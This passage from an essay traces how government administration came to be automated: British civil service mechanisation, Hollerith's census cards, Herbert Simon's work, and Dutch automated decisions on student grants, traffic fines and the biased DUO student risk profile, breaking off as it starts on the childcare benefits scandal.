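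5. *Who sets the ends?* Continuity requires that ministers or legislators choose what the software pursues, and that somebody can trace its decisions back to them. A model can shift this choice without anyone intending it. Parliament may ask an office to help people into work, and a designer may translate this into a prediction of who will find a job within six months, because that is what the data record. If the agency's own experts end up choosing the ends, Weber, who saw political masters as amateurs facing experts, would hardly have been surprised. If a private supplier chooses them, the agency has moved further from his model. And if they change with the wishes of one powerful person, whom no rule binds, the closest match in Weber is patrimonial rule.

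## How government offices were mechanised before AI

The continuity argument implies that the machines that led to AI grew out of the work of government offices, rather than arriving from elsewhere and remaking them. Heidelberg even calls bureaucracy the organisational condition underlying the rise of AI. Much of the historical evidence for a view like this comes from Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* (2003), which follows the British civil service and its machines from the nineteenth century to the early twenty-first. According to the summary by its publisher, Penguin Random House, Agar concludes that the general-purpose computer is "the apotheosis of the civil servant", or the clerk in his most perfect form.

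### Mechanical work before machines

In 1848 the British government proposed a higher income tax to cover a deficit. After an outcry in Parliament, it set up committees to look for savings instead. Witnesses told one committee about able young men who spent their first years in the job copying documents, and about a chief clerk at the Home Office who had taken fifty-three years to reach his post. Charles Trevelyan, the permanent head of the Treasury, proposed two classes of clerk. University graduates would do the intellectual work, and a lower class would do the mechanical work, which was then mostly copying by hand.

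Trevelyan's idea had precedents. Henry Taylor, a senior clerk at the Colonial Office, had used the words "intellectual" and "mechanical" in an 1836 book on administration, and his department already had a copying section. The committee rejected Trevelyan's proposal on the odd ground that if the change was good, every other department would have to make it too.

From 1848 Trevelyan sat on fifteen inquiries into government departments and, according to PoliticsHome (2024), became fixated on dividing the work. The Spectator's *Reorganization of the Civil Service* (1854) says such inquiries found that some clerks had too much to do while others had too little, that sections hardly communicated and repeated each other's work, and that fixed rules of promotion encouraged apathy. Because the same faults turned up in office after office, the investigators began to think of a single remedy. Trevelyan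 and Stafford Northcote, a politician who had joined him on several of the inquiries, set it out in 1854 in about twenty-two pages, now known as the Northcote-Trevelyan report. They wanted the service to recruit by competitive examination, promote on merit, and separate intellectual from mechanical labour.

Examinations and promotion on merit fit Weber's model closely because they replaced patronage with rules. The division of labour fits less well, because Weber's official knows the rules and applies them to cases, whereas Trevelyan's mechanical clerk carries out a step that somebody else has specified. A machine that could not exercise judgement could take over the clerk's work but not the official's.

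Reform came slowly. The Home Office made some economies but refused to divide its clerks. In 1861 Northcote asked in the House of Commons whether the government had done anything to improve the division of labour, and the Chancellor replied that it was not yet in a position to act, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Most departments adopted open competition only in 1870. Meanwhile, routine work increased as the service grew from about 16,000 staff in 1854 to 282,000 in 1914 and 1.16 million in 1944, according to the Civil Service blog's *timeless values in an age of change* (2015).

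Agar thinks that the reformers wanted trust as well as economy. According to Weller's (2005) review of his book *The Government Machine*, he reasons that the public distrusted an ineffective bureaucracy, and that a service that worked like an impartial machine would seem independent of whichever party was in power. Agar had made a similar point in an earlier book on the mathematician Alan Turing. According to Simply Charly's *Turing and the Universal Machine*, he wrote there that the authorities "cast the civil service as a machine" when the lower classes were gaining influence over government and the state needed many more workers.

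All this happened before the offices had many machines. In the review article *Machinations*, Brown (2013) explains Agar's distinction between discursive mechanisation, in which people describe and organise work as if it were mechanical, and material mechanisation, in which they install equipment. In Britain, discursive mechanisation came before material mechanisation.

### The mechanisers

Once routine work had its own staff, officials could propose machines for it. Punched-card equipment reached Britain in the early twentieth century, and the First World War increased demand for it. In 1916 an army officer, Major Sidney George Partridge, urged every organisation to take "the replacement of the human agent by the mechanical" as far as it could. Between the wars, the civil service assigned card punching to its writing assistants, who also did the older kinds of Trevelyan's mechanical work,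 such as copying by hand and filling in forms.

According to Brown, Agar found that the keenest supporters of mechanisation were executive officers, who ranked one level below the graduates at the top of the civil service and saw it as a cause that could raise their own standing. The Treasury took up mechanisation in the mid-twentieth century largely to gain more control over other departments, which it pursued through a group of experts called Organisation and Methods. Some of the mechanisers were amateur actors, and they once staged scenes of office drudgery to convince senior officials that much of the service's work was routine enough for a machine.

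The machines had strong support inside the bureaucracy, but the motives were less lofty than "rationalisation" suggests. Middle-ranking specialists gained status, and the Treasury gained power over other departments. It is harder to say whether the public got faster or better administration. Brown notes that, on the Second World War, Agar says more about the attempt to run the country through information than about how well it succeeded.

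Agar's clearest case of an office giving rise to a computer is Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War. He describes it as something like a factory, where staff built up huge registers of German technical terms, separate sections each did a defined part of the work, and punched-card machines searched the files for matches. Popular accounts dwell instead on a few brilliant individuals and on Colossus, an early electronic computer. Bletchley added Colossus at the very end of 1943, as one of several machines it placed where work piled up.

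### How a person became a card

The United States mechanised its census half a century earlier. Herman Hollerith, an engineer, had worked on the 1880 census, in which clerks made tally marks in small squares and then added them up. They had to go through the returns again for each new combination of facts, such as age and occupation. In *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889), Hollerith calculated that listing the more than 62 million people in the next census, one to a line and half an inch apart, would fill a strip of paper over 500 miles long. Clerks would have to go over this strip repeatedly. They could sort handwritten cards instead, but the cards would make a stack over ten miles high and weigh about 450 tons.

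He proposed to replace both with holes in cards. His plan went as follows:

1. An enumerator visits each household and writes down the particulars of everyone in it. For 1890 these included race, sex, age, marital status, occupation and months out of work, as Frank Leslie's Illustrated Newspaper's *The Hollerith Method Of Statistical Tabulation* told its readers.
2. At the census office, a clerk punches the code of the enumerator's district into five or six cards at a time, and numbers each card to match a person's entry on the return.
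3. A clerk copies the person's answers onto the card with a keyboard punch. A hole in one of two squares gives the sex. Two holes give the age, one for the tens and one for the units, so that a 21-year-old has a hole at 2 in one set and at 1 in the other. A pair of letters gives the occupation.
4. An operator lays the card in a press and pulls down a handle, which lowers a box of spring-mounted pins. The card pushes back every pin that meets solid paper. Where there is a hole, the pin goes through into a small cup of mercury and closes an electric circuit.
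5. The current moves a counter on by one. Relays, which are switches worked by electricity, can combine several facts, so that the counter for native white men advances only if the card has the holes for all three.
6. The current can also open the lid of one compartment in a sorting box. The operator drops the card in with the right hand while the left puts the next card in the press.

The cards in the actual census had 12 rows and 24 columns, according to History of Information, which gave 288 places for a hole.

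WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) describes the 1889 contest after which the census office chose Hollerith's system. Each entrant processed the same sample of returns from St. Louis. Hollerith took 72.5 hours to record the data, while his two rivals took 100.5 and 144.5. He then took 5.5 hours to tabulate them, while his rivals took 44.5 and 55.5. He was therefore at least eight times as fast as his rivals at counting, but at most about twice as fast at recording. Punching by hand was still slow, and Hollerith himself expected the speed of a census to depend on how many clerks there were and how fast they could punch.

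The St. Louis contest is a better guide to the time saved than the usual, more dramatic figures, because everyone in it did the same work. American Scientist's *How Herman Hollerith Counted America and the World* (2023) says that the 1880 census took seven years and that a rough count for 1890 was ready in six weeks, but a rough count is a much smaller job than a full set of tables.

Hollerith valued his machines more for the new tables they made affordable than for their speed, and called the savings "insignificant" by comparison. In 1880 enumerators had asked people their marital status, but the office never tabulated the answers, which Hollerith put down to lack of money. Demand for detail was rising nonetheless. The census had sorted people into 14 age groups in 1860 and 25 in 1870. In 1880 it used single years of age, over 100 categories, because so many people had requested them. For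 1890 Congress ordered separate figures for "blacks, mulattoes, quadroons, and octoroons". Francis Walker, who had run the 1880 census, told Hollerith that tabulation could go on almost without limit and that where to stop was "purely a question of time and money".

In this case the bureaucracy clearly wanted more categories before the machine existed, and the machine then made each further category easier to add. It is harder to say whether the machine itself came from within the bureaucracy. Hollerith learned of the problem as a census employee, but he solved it as an independent inventor and leased his equipment to the government. The Census Bureau could still do without him at that stage, and after he raised the price in 1900 it sent most of his machines back and developed its own for the 1910 census.

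The census also differs from the kind of administration Weber described because it counted people rather than deciding their cases. The counter advanced without regard for persons, but it did not determine who received a pension. The system could also identify individuals, since the number on each card led back to one person's entry and the sorting box could pick out everybody with a given combination of traits. The historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi, reviewing Agar's book in *A Big Brother's dream machine* (Times Higher Education, 2004), mentions that the Nazis used punched cards to help identify people for deportation to concentration camps. Weber had warned that a bureaucratic apparatus works for anyone who gains control of it, and the same is true of its card files.

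### Was the computer modelled on a clerk?

A tabulator does the job it is wired for, while a general-purpose computer carries out whatever instructions it receives. Agar sees the civil service as a general-purpose machine, since the same clerks will administer whatever policy ministers choose. According to Weller's summary, Agar argues against the usual histories that the civil service framed what a computer was and what it could do. Brown adds that the division between generalists who gave instructions and staff who carried them out mirrors the components of a computer. Brown also describes Weber's "lifeless machine" of bureaucracy evolving into one that is literally lifeless. Weber actually called bureaucracy the living machine, which fits Agar's view that the human organisation came first.

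Turing's work gives Agar some support. In 1936 Turing defined computation by comparing a machine with a person who calculates on paper, one small step at a time. "Computer" was then a job title. In a 1950 paper he wrote that a human computer follows fixed rules, perhaps from a book, and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". This description would also fit a junior official in Weber's account of bureaucracy.

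But the resemblance between Turing's computer and a clerk does not establish that Turing had the civil service in mind. The computer does sums, so it is more like the staff who calculated tables for an observatory than a clerk with a caseload. Turing was also trying to settle a question in mathematical logic, and Max Newman, who had taught him, later called the description of the universal machine "entirely theoretical in purpose".

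Brown, who admires the book, raises a different difficulty. If offices had to organise themselves for the computer before it could arrive, they seem to have adapted to a machine that did not yet exist. He answers that people take up inventions that help with what they already do, and that inventions that fit no existing task tend to fail. Because only the successful ones are visible in hindsight, the past seems to have been preparing for them. Britain's wartime air defence, for example, passed reports from radar stations and observers through standard steps that people drew as flow charts, much as Cold War computers later processed such reports. Yet Brown finds no necessary direct causal link between the two, of the kind that connects Bletchley's organisation with Colossus.

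Ceruzzi's review in Times Higher Education is favourable too. He agrees that government became more machine-like while inventors developed machines to serve it, and that neither simply caused the other. His reservation is about the computer, which, unlike a tabulator, can use the result of one step to decide what to do next. He thinks this flexibility left governments as far as ever from the certainty they wanted. It also brought the machine closer to Weber's official. A tabulator can count the students whose parents earn less than a set amount, but a computer can also test each student's case and calculate the grant, as computers in the Dutch grants office later did.

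Agar's claim is convincing if it means that government offices supplied the routines, the problems and many of the users for which people built information machines. Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that the designers of the computer copied the clerk. The civil service had once helped to shape its machines, but in the last three decades of the twentieth century it increasingly had to buy what others had made. Weller and Brown both report from Agar's closing chapters that the British government contracted out more and more of its computing in this period and came to depend on private companies.

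### Herbert Simon's route from administration to AI

The American political scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) links bureaucracy and AI more directly, because he worked on both. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. Economic theory suggested that the city would divide the money so that an extra dollar would do as much good spent on supervising children as on maintaining the grounds. Simon found that nobody made that calculation. Officials favoured the spending that their own department's work had taught them to care about.

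Simon developed the point in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how people in organisations decide. People have limited knowledge, attention and ability to calculate, a condition he later called bounded rationality. They cannot compare every option, so they search until they find one that is good enough, which he called "satisficing". An organisation makes decisions manageable by giving each member a narrow goal, a selection of facts and some procedures to take as given. Weber had stressed that rules bind officials, and Simon argued that rules also spare officials from having to think about everything at once. Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi draw on this idea when they compare AI with bureaucracies and markets.

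In 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, often called the first AI program. It proved theorems in mathematical logic. Trying every possible proof would have taken far too long, so the program used rules of thumb, such as working backwards from the theorem towards something already proved, and it stopped at the first proof it found. Simon had described administrators as searching in much the same way. Before the program could run on a computer, Simon gathered his family and some students, gave each a card with one part of the program on it, and had them prove theorems by following the cards, much as clerks in an office each follow written instructions for their part of a task.

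Computing also influenced how Simon described office work. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he called a decision "programmed" to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, such as working out the pay of an employee who has been ill. Decisions are "nonprogrammed" when they are new or too complex for such a procedure. The distinction resembles Trevelyan's between mechanical and intellectual work, but Simon said he had borrowed the word "program" from computing. His AI research drew on logic and psychology as well as the study of offices. Newell had come to AI through simulating an air-defence centre, where he saw a computer print maps of radar signals and realised that it could handle symbols as well as numbers.

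Simon's career is good evidence that AI and the study of administration share part of their origin. They also share similar aims, since Trevelyan, Hollerith and Simon all wanted to save scarce human attention by turning work into procedure. But later systems differ in how they work. A program of coded rules is a close descendant of the clerk's instructions, and people can still read it as such. Predictive models and language models get their settings from data. In principle, a very large group of people could carry out a language model's arithmetic from cards, as Simon's family did with the Logic Theorist. Simon's family could read on their cards which step of the proof they were carrying out, but this group would have only numbers to multiply and add, and could not say what rule they were following.

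## Dutch student grants and traffic fines

By the end of the twentieth century, rule-based computer programs made most routine decisions about student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this came about, starting from the "street-level bureaucrat". The American political scientist Michael Lipsky used this term for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Written rules never anticipate every case, and Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of welfare workers, police officers and similar employees therefore effectively become the policy.

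### Judging need in person

For a long time the Dutch Ministry of Education treated a scholarship more as a favour than as a right. Officials in its State Student Grants Department decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to give. If the parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, the officials estimated the family's income. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Mostly the same students applied every year, so most officials knew them, and some officials phoned them to ask how they were doing. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car, and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

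This office was less bureaucratic, in Weber's sense, than it looked. It had a hierarchy, and superiors signed off decisions, but its grants resembled the favours of a patrimonial lord because applicants could not look up a rule about cars or sewing and plan accordingly. At first, the computers brought the administration closer to Weber's model.

The department began using computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. To print letters from templates, it needed fixed categories of decision. To sort applications into those categories, it needed a standard method of assessment. Once it had that method, it knew which facts it needed and could ask for them on a form. The growing number of applicants also pushed the department to standardise. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for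 each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

A new Student Finance Act confirmed the change in 1986 by setting out in great detail how to assess applications. The ministry's grants directorate became an independent agency, whose staff mainly typed students' forms into the computer. A program then calculated and printed the decision, and nobody assessed the application unless the student objected.

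Discretion had therefore shrunk in practice well before parliament removed it by law. Bovens and Zouridis note that politicians approved the new rules and the spending on computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency. This counts against the view that software simply carries out what a legislature has decided.

The agency reorganised again around 1996. Many students were complaining, and the staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Students increasingly entered their own data, so the agency needed fewer people to type it in. It also connected its computers to those of other public bodies to get income data from the tax authorities and personal details from the municipalities.

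### From the roadside warning to the fixed fine

Until 1990 the Dutch authorities dealt with speeding under criminal law, which required someone to judge each case individually. A police officer who stopped a speeding car could give a warning or write a ticket, depending on the impression the driver made. Legally, the ticket was an offer to avoid prosecution by paying. If the driver did not pay, the public prosecutor looked at the case afresh and could drop it or propose another sum, usually a higher one. The remaining cases went to a judge, who almost always imposed a fine. If the driver ignored that too, usually not much happened, though in rare cases the police came to his door to collect.

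At each stage somebody could ask why the driver had been speeding, whether he had done it before and whether he had put anyone in danger. The police, the prosecutors and the court payment office began to computerise their records in the late 1970s, but they kept most of their role in judging cases for another decade.

In 1990 the government moved ordinary traffic offences into administrative law and introduced a large computer system to connect the bodies involved. Cameras now photograph the number plates of speeding cars. Police staff enter the data, and software at a new collection agency, the CJIB, generates and sends the fines. A driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. A prosecutor looks at the case if the driver appeals, but few drivers appealed when Bovens and Zouridis wrote.

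Under the old system, a driver who could show convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing might get his fine reduced. The new law did not allow such reductions, and the CJIB had nobody equipped to consider drivers' explanations. The agency at first thought that drivers should not be able to contact it, and left its telephone number off the penalty notice.

### Street level, screen level and system level

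Bovens and Zouridis use these cases to describe a change from street-level to screen-level and then to system-level bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens, judge their cases, and use computers at most to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but they enter the facts into fixed templates and follow steps that a program sets. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the process, or help citizens who have questions and objections.

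| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Record data | Assess cases with staff | Carry out the whole process and communicate with citizens |
| Human part in a routine case | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for those who carry them out |

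Both Dutch agencies were still moving towards the system level in 2002. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to "decision-making factories", agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

Some laws are easier to turn into software than others. Many rules have an "if-then" structure, such as "if a car exceeds the limit by a certain amount, then the fine is a certain sum", and a programmer can translate these into code almost line by line. Other laws set a goal or list interests and leave an official to weigh them. A programmer can do little with a law that asks whether a student deserves support until someone decides what "deserves" means and which recorded facts will stand for it. Legislators who value certainty and equal treatment tend to write detailed criteria and exceptions,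 so a legal culture of the kind Weber described produces laws that are easier to automate.

Large caseloads and central management also help, because they make automation worthwhile. In turn, an agency that has bought computers comes under pressure to centralise, standardise its work and ask for more detailed rules. Bovens and Zouridis think this still requires a coalition of lawyers and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency.

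Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the result of full automation may be "the zenith of legal rational authority". Weber's official was supposed to decide without regard for persons, but nobody could be sure that he did. A program that calculates grants is not influenced by opinions about the applicant and, as Bovens and Zouridis put it, "will not look out the window". The agency's decision can in principle match the legislature's rule exactly. They cite research at comparable agencies by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions were legally much better when software fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis infer that the screen-level office may be worse for the rule of law than either the street-level or the system-level office.

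But "zenith" describes how faithfully an agency carries out rules, and Weber also wanted people to be able to calculate what the office would do. To do that, they need to know the rules the program follows. Bovens and Zouridis recommended that agencies publish their decision trees and checklists online, which would let a student check her grant and challenge the interpretation of the law behind it.

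### Where the discretion went

A statute never specifies everything a program needs, so somebody has to choose a definition of income, fix the meaning of a vague term and decide which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal policy staff and computing experts have therefore become the new equivalent of street-level bureaucrats. Designers of the student finance system, for example, based their code for the travel expenses scheme on an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just the students whose cases a single clerk handles.

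This discretion is harder to supervise with the usual legal tools. Courts and appeal boards check how an official applied a general rule to one person, but a designer writes something close to the general rule. Bovens and Zouridis therefore thought parliament should review the digital version of a law as well as its text, with expert help if necessary.

The other difficulty is hard cases, in which the rule fits the facts badly. A person can be treated arbitrarily because an official dislikes her, but also because nobody is allowed to consider a fact that obviously matters, such as a missing traffic sign. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when the outcome is patently unjust, and panels of citizens who could point out where the software produced absurd results. Both remedies bring back some of the judgement that automation removed. Unlike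 officials in the old grants office, however, an official who uses a hardship clause must say why the case is exceptional.

Eighteen years later the two scholars returned to the subject with Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar who had studied Dutch child benefit and income tax. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found that system-level agencies had by then formed chains. When a child is born, the municipality registers the birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit that the parents normally only have to check. The result then goes to the body that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers start preparing an application for that supplement. Software made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions in 2014. In income tax, it decided about 90 per cent of some 11 million returns a year, and other agencies used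 the income it established as the official figure for their own schemes.

A mistake can pass down the same chain, because agencies mostly do not check the data they receive and expect citizens to report errors. Correcting a mistake legally often means changing a decision retroactively, which many of the computer systems could not easily do. In the systems van Eck studied, staff could not delete a withdrawn decision once it had been stored as a code in a database. They could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

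Zouridis and his co-authors also cast doubt on the claim that people can read coded rules. The tax and child benefit programs had grown by additions over many years, and even computing experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. If nobody can find the rule, an agency can still treat like cases alike, but it will struggle to explain its decisions. A system of coded rules can therefore lose Weber's "rationally debatable" reasons, even if it makes no statistical predictions.

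Civil servants still handle the cases that the software sets aside. At the Social Insurance Bank, these were mostly possible frauds and families with some connection abroad, for whom data were missing or the law was too complicated or expensive to code. Because the software sets aside cases that are hard for a computer, it may still decide the case of a family whose circumstances are unusual but whose data are complete, even though Bovens and Zouridis had wanted a hardship clause for such cases.

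Meanwhile the designers had gained more freedom. The CJIB housed a small group of software developers in a separate building, where they thought up improvements and periodically proposed them to management. Data analysts, who look for patterns across many cases, had also gained wide discretion. They might suggest which tax returns to examine more closely or which debts to pursue. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve such proposals, so the formal chain of command was intact. Zouridis and colleagues doubted that political control had kept up with this growing discretion, but said nobody had yet studied the question systematically.

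### Do officials who work with software lose their discretion?

Bovens and Zouridis based their account on two agencies where routine casework almost vanished. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, studied what happens when software takes over only part of the work. In autumn 2018 they surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms. Some inspectors had begun to use a program called INSPECT, which combined available information with the inspector's observations and produced a verdict, possibly including a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

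De Boer and Raaphorst analysed complete answers from 549 inspectors, of whom 82 used INSPECT. They asked how strictly the inspectors applied rules, and how much they explained rules, considered circumstances and took account of the views of others, such as colleagues. They also asked whether the authority's enforcement policy felt like a harness in which the inspector could not easily move. They expected inspectors who used INSPECT to feel they had less discretion, and therefore to be stricter and less responsive.

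The results only partly supported this. Inspectors who used INSPECT were somewhat stricter about rules and felt they had somewhat less discretion, but they also paid more attention to the opinions of others. They were no less inclined to explain rules and consider circumstances. The feeling of having less discretion did not account for the differences in how they enforced the rules.

These effects were small, with standardised coefficients of about 0.1, where 0 would mean no relationship. Only the one for strictness was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. De Boer and Raaphorst compared users with non-users at a single point in time, so the two groups may have differed before the program was introduced. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how software changes inspectors' behaviour. But inspectors still had to walk through the slaughterhouse and decide what to write down,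 and the survey does count against the assumption that discretion disappears once an agency introduces a decision program. The minister stopped the program's development in April 2019 because it cost too much and its managers had run the project badly.

### Is it freer to be ruled by a program?

The story of the grants office can make the loss of discretion look like a gain, because students no longer had to hope that the head of the department was away from the window. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) develops this intuition into a philosophical argument based on republican political theory, particularly Philip Pettit's. Pettit holds that people are unfree when they depend on someone else's arbitrary will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes.

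Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone dominates you if he can interfere in your choices intentionally and without adequate control.
2. The rule of law reduces domination because it binds officials to general rules.
3. Laws do not apply themselves, so officials keep some discretion, and within it citizens still depend on their will.
4. A program has no will of its own, and it applies its criteria in the same way to everyone.
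5. People who value the rule of law because it reduces domination should therefore also value automation, which reduces domination further.

Pettit would resist the third step because he thinks discretion is harmless if citizens can contest decisions, have good grounds to trust the officials, share equal influence over the laws, and can accept the reasons behind them. Sparks and Jayaram answer with the example of a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens approved that standard democratically and can complain afterwards, the person facing a search still depends on the individual officer's judgment.

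One objection is that the program passes on the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the designer must still fix the criteria in advance and cannot adjust them to the individual. They add that a program can be free of its designers' will altogether if elected representatives or their delegates introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone could accept. The Dutch agencies met some of these demanding conditions, but where parliament had little idea what the designers were doing, it is doubtful that representatives controlled the program in the required sense.

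Sparks and Jayaram try to explain why they themselves feel uneasy about a society that runs this way. People who deal with an official can blame her, and she can feel the blame, which gives them a little influence over how she treats them. A program cannot feel blame, and its designer can often say that he did not foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to the frustration of dealing with a clerk who must follow the rules. Weber praised officials for keeping feeling out of their work, but on this argument citizens lose some influence over how they are treated when nobody is left who could feel ashamed.

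Another reply to Sparks and Jayaram is that uneven enforcement can make a strict law milder, as it did on Dutch roads in the 1980s. The rule on speeding was the same for everyone, but officers let some drivers off with a warning, prosecutors waived some cases, and some fines went uncollected. After 1990 the state came much closer to enforcing the law as written.

This shows that a law can become harsher without parliament changing it, though the old leniency was not necessarily fair. The officer let drivers off with a warning if they made the right impression on him, and uncollected fines benefited people who ignored letters. Consistent enforcement may also make voters notice a harsh rule they used to escape, and they can ask parliament to change it. The missing traffic sign is a better reason to keep some discretion, because a prosecutor who took it into account was correcting a rule written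 without that case in mind rather than showing mercy.

### A risk score for students who lived away from home

The grants agency later became part of DUO, the Dutch education ministry's executive agency. Students who lived away from their parents could receive a larger grant, and software could calculate it from their registered addresses. But the register showed only where students said they lived. In 2007 social investigators in the region of Twente reported that they often came across students registered at addresses where they did not live.

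DUO's predecessor and the Twente investigators responded by drawing up a risk profile to select students for home visits. They chose the criteria from experience, common sense and patterns they found in lists of students, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. In 2010 they refined the weights using data on 934 students, but did not document their reasons. DUO began using the profile in 2012.

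The profile was a set of coded rules that produced a risk score, with weights that people had set. It did not learn from data. DUO calculated each score with this formula:

*Risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)*

R1 was 1.2 for students in the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 came from a table that combined the student's age with the distance between her address and her parents'. Younger students and students who lived closer to their parents generally received more points. R3 was an adjustment based on the ages in DUO's records and the municipal register, and on how long the student had lived away.

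Suppose four students have the same age, distance and registration history, and R2 and R3 add up to 70 for each. The figure of 70 is illustrative, but the weights and risk bands are DUO's.

| Education | Calculation | Score | Risk band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower vocational | 1.2 × 70 | 84 | Very high (80–180) |
| Higher vocational | 1.1 × 70 | 77 | High (60–79) |
| Higher professional | 1 × 70 | 70 | High (60–79) |
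| University | 0.8 × 70 | 56 | Average (40–59) |

Only the university student stays below 60, the score at which DUO considered a student high risk. A student in lower vocational education reached 60 when R2 and R3 added up to 50, while a university student needed a total of 75.

DUO employees, not the score, determined who received a visit. They went through a list of the students in each region, usually from the highest score down. They removed some groups, such as couples and residents of student houses, and could move other students up if their living situation looked unusual. The list also showed each student's name, address and date of birth. Algorithm Audit found no clear protocol for this selection, and said it was hard to find out how employees actually chose.

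After removing the officer who judged applicants by appearances, the agency created a job in which employees judged them by their living arrangements. These employees had instructions to look out for students registered near their parents, although the score already counted distance. In 2014, students who lived in the same postcode area as a parent had scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of being selected for a visit was 8.3 times the average.

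In random samples from 2014 and 2017, fewer than 4 per cent of students had wrongly received the larger grant. Among the students DUO selected through the profile and its employees' choices, the figure was 38.9 per cent in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019. DUO's selection was roughly ten times better than chance, but most of the students it selected had done nothing wrong.

These figures describe the whole process, so they do not show that each criterion in the profile was justified. The random samples contained only 387 and 293 students, with about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. Algorithm Audit found that some distances were consistently linked to misuse, while age was not. Education was linked to misuse in the 2014 sample but not in the 2017 one. There was therefore too little evidence for the multiplier that separates the four students in the example.

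In 2023 Dutch journalists reported figures from lawyers whose student clients DUO had accused of misuse. Of these 376 students, 367 had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, so the figures could not show how much more often DUO checked students with a migration background, but they prompted questions in parliament. The Dutch government later confirmed that the profile went out of use in June 2023.

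In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups, according to the traits in the profile, to see who had received high scores. They had no data on each student's origins, so they used national statistics to estimate how many in each group had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The profile had marked half the students in the highest-scoring group as high risk, and an estimated 41 per cent of that group had such a background. In the lowest-scoring group, it had marked 3 per cent as high risk, and an estimated 10 per cent had such a background.

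The profile did not include origin, but two of its criteria were partial proxies for it, because students with a non-European background were more likely than others to be in vocational education and to live within ten kilometres of their parents. Age was not a simple proxy, because young students in general were less likely to have a non-European background.

Under European law, this is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the authority cannot show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The Dutch technology publication Computable reported that the Dutch Data Protection Authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria and concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful.

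The employees' choices added to the problem. The accounting firm PwC found that civil servants carried out more checks in areas with relatively many immigrants (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Figures from the national statistics office later showed that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low (Erasmus Magazine, *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024). Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone intended to discriminate.

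This is a difficult case for Sparks and Jayaram. They argue that designers can reliably restrict a program to acceptable factors, but education, age and distance might well have seemed acceptable. They also mention philosophers such as Dorothea Gädeke, who think that people can be dominated through the unequal standing a system gives them, even if nobody intends it. That view describes the students' position better than a theory about the will of officials does.

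DUO's three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments, but Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO that they might be biased. After the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. It apparently never considered indirect discrimination. Bovens and Zouridis had hoped that open decision trees would let citizens hold designers to account. People could read DUO's criteria, but to see their effect they also needed statistics on students' origins, which DUO did not have.

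DUO had scored more than 350,000 students with the profile by the time it was withdrawn. In 2024 the education minister apologised on the government's behalf for the indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

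## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

While DUO was scoring students, Dutch authorities were conducting a harsher search for fraud in childcare benefits. The search left parents with debts of tens of thousands of euros and led the government to resign in January 2021.

Researchers blame the scandal on a harsh law, a discriminatory model, or linked databases that carried an accusation from one office to the next. Which explanation one accepts affects whether the scandal supports the view that government AI continues Weber's bureaucracy. A harsh rule that officials apply to everyone fits his account, but an accusation that nobody can trace or withdraw is harder to find there.

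### A benefit that parents might have to pay back

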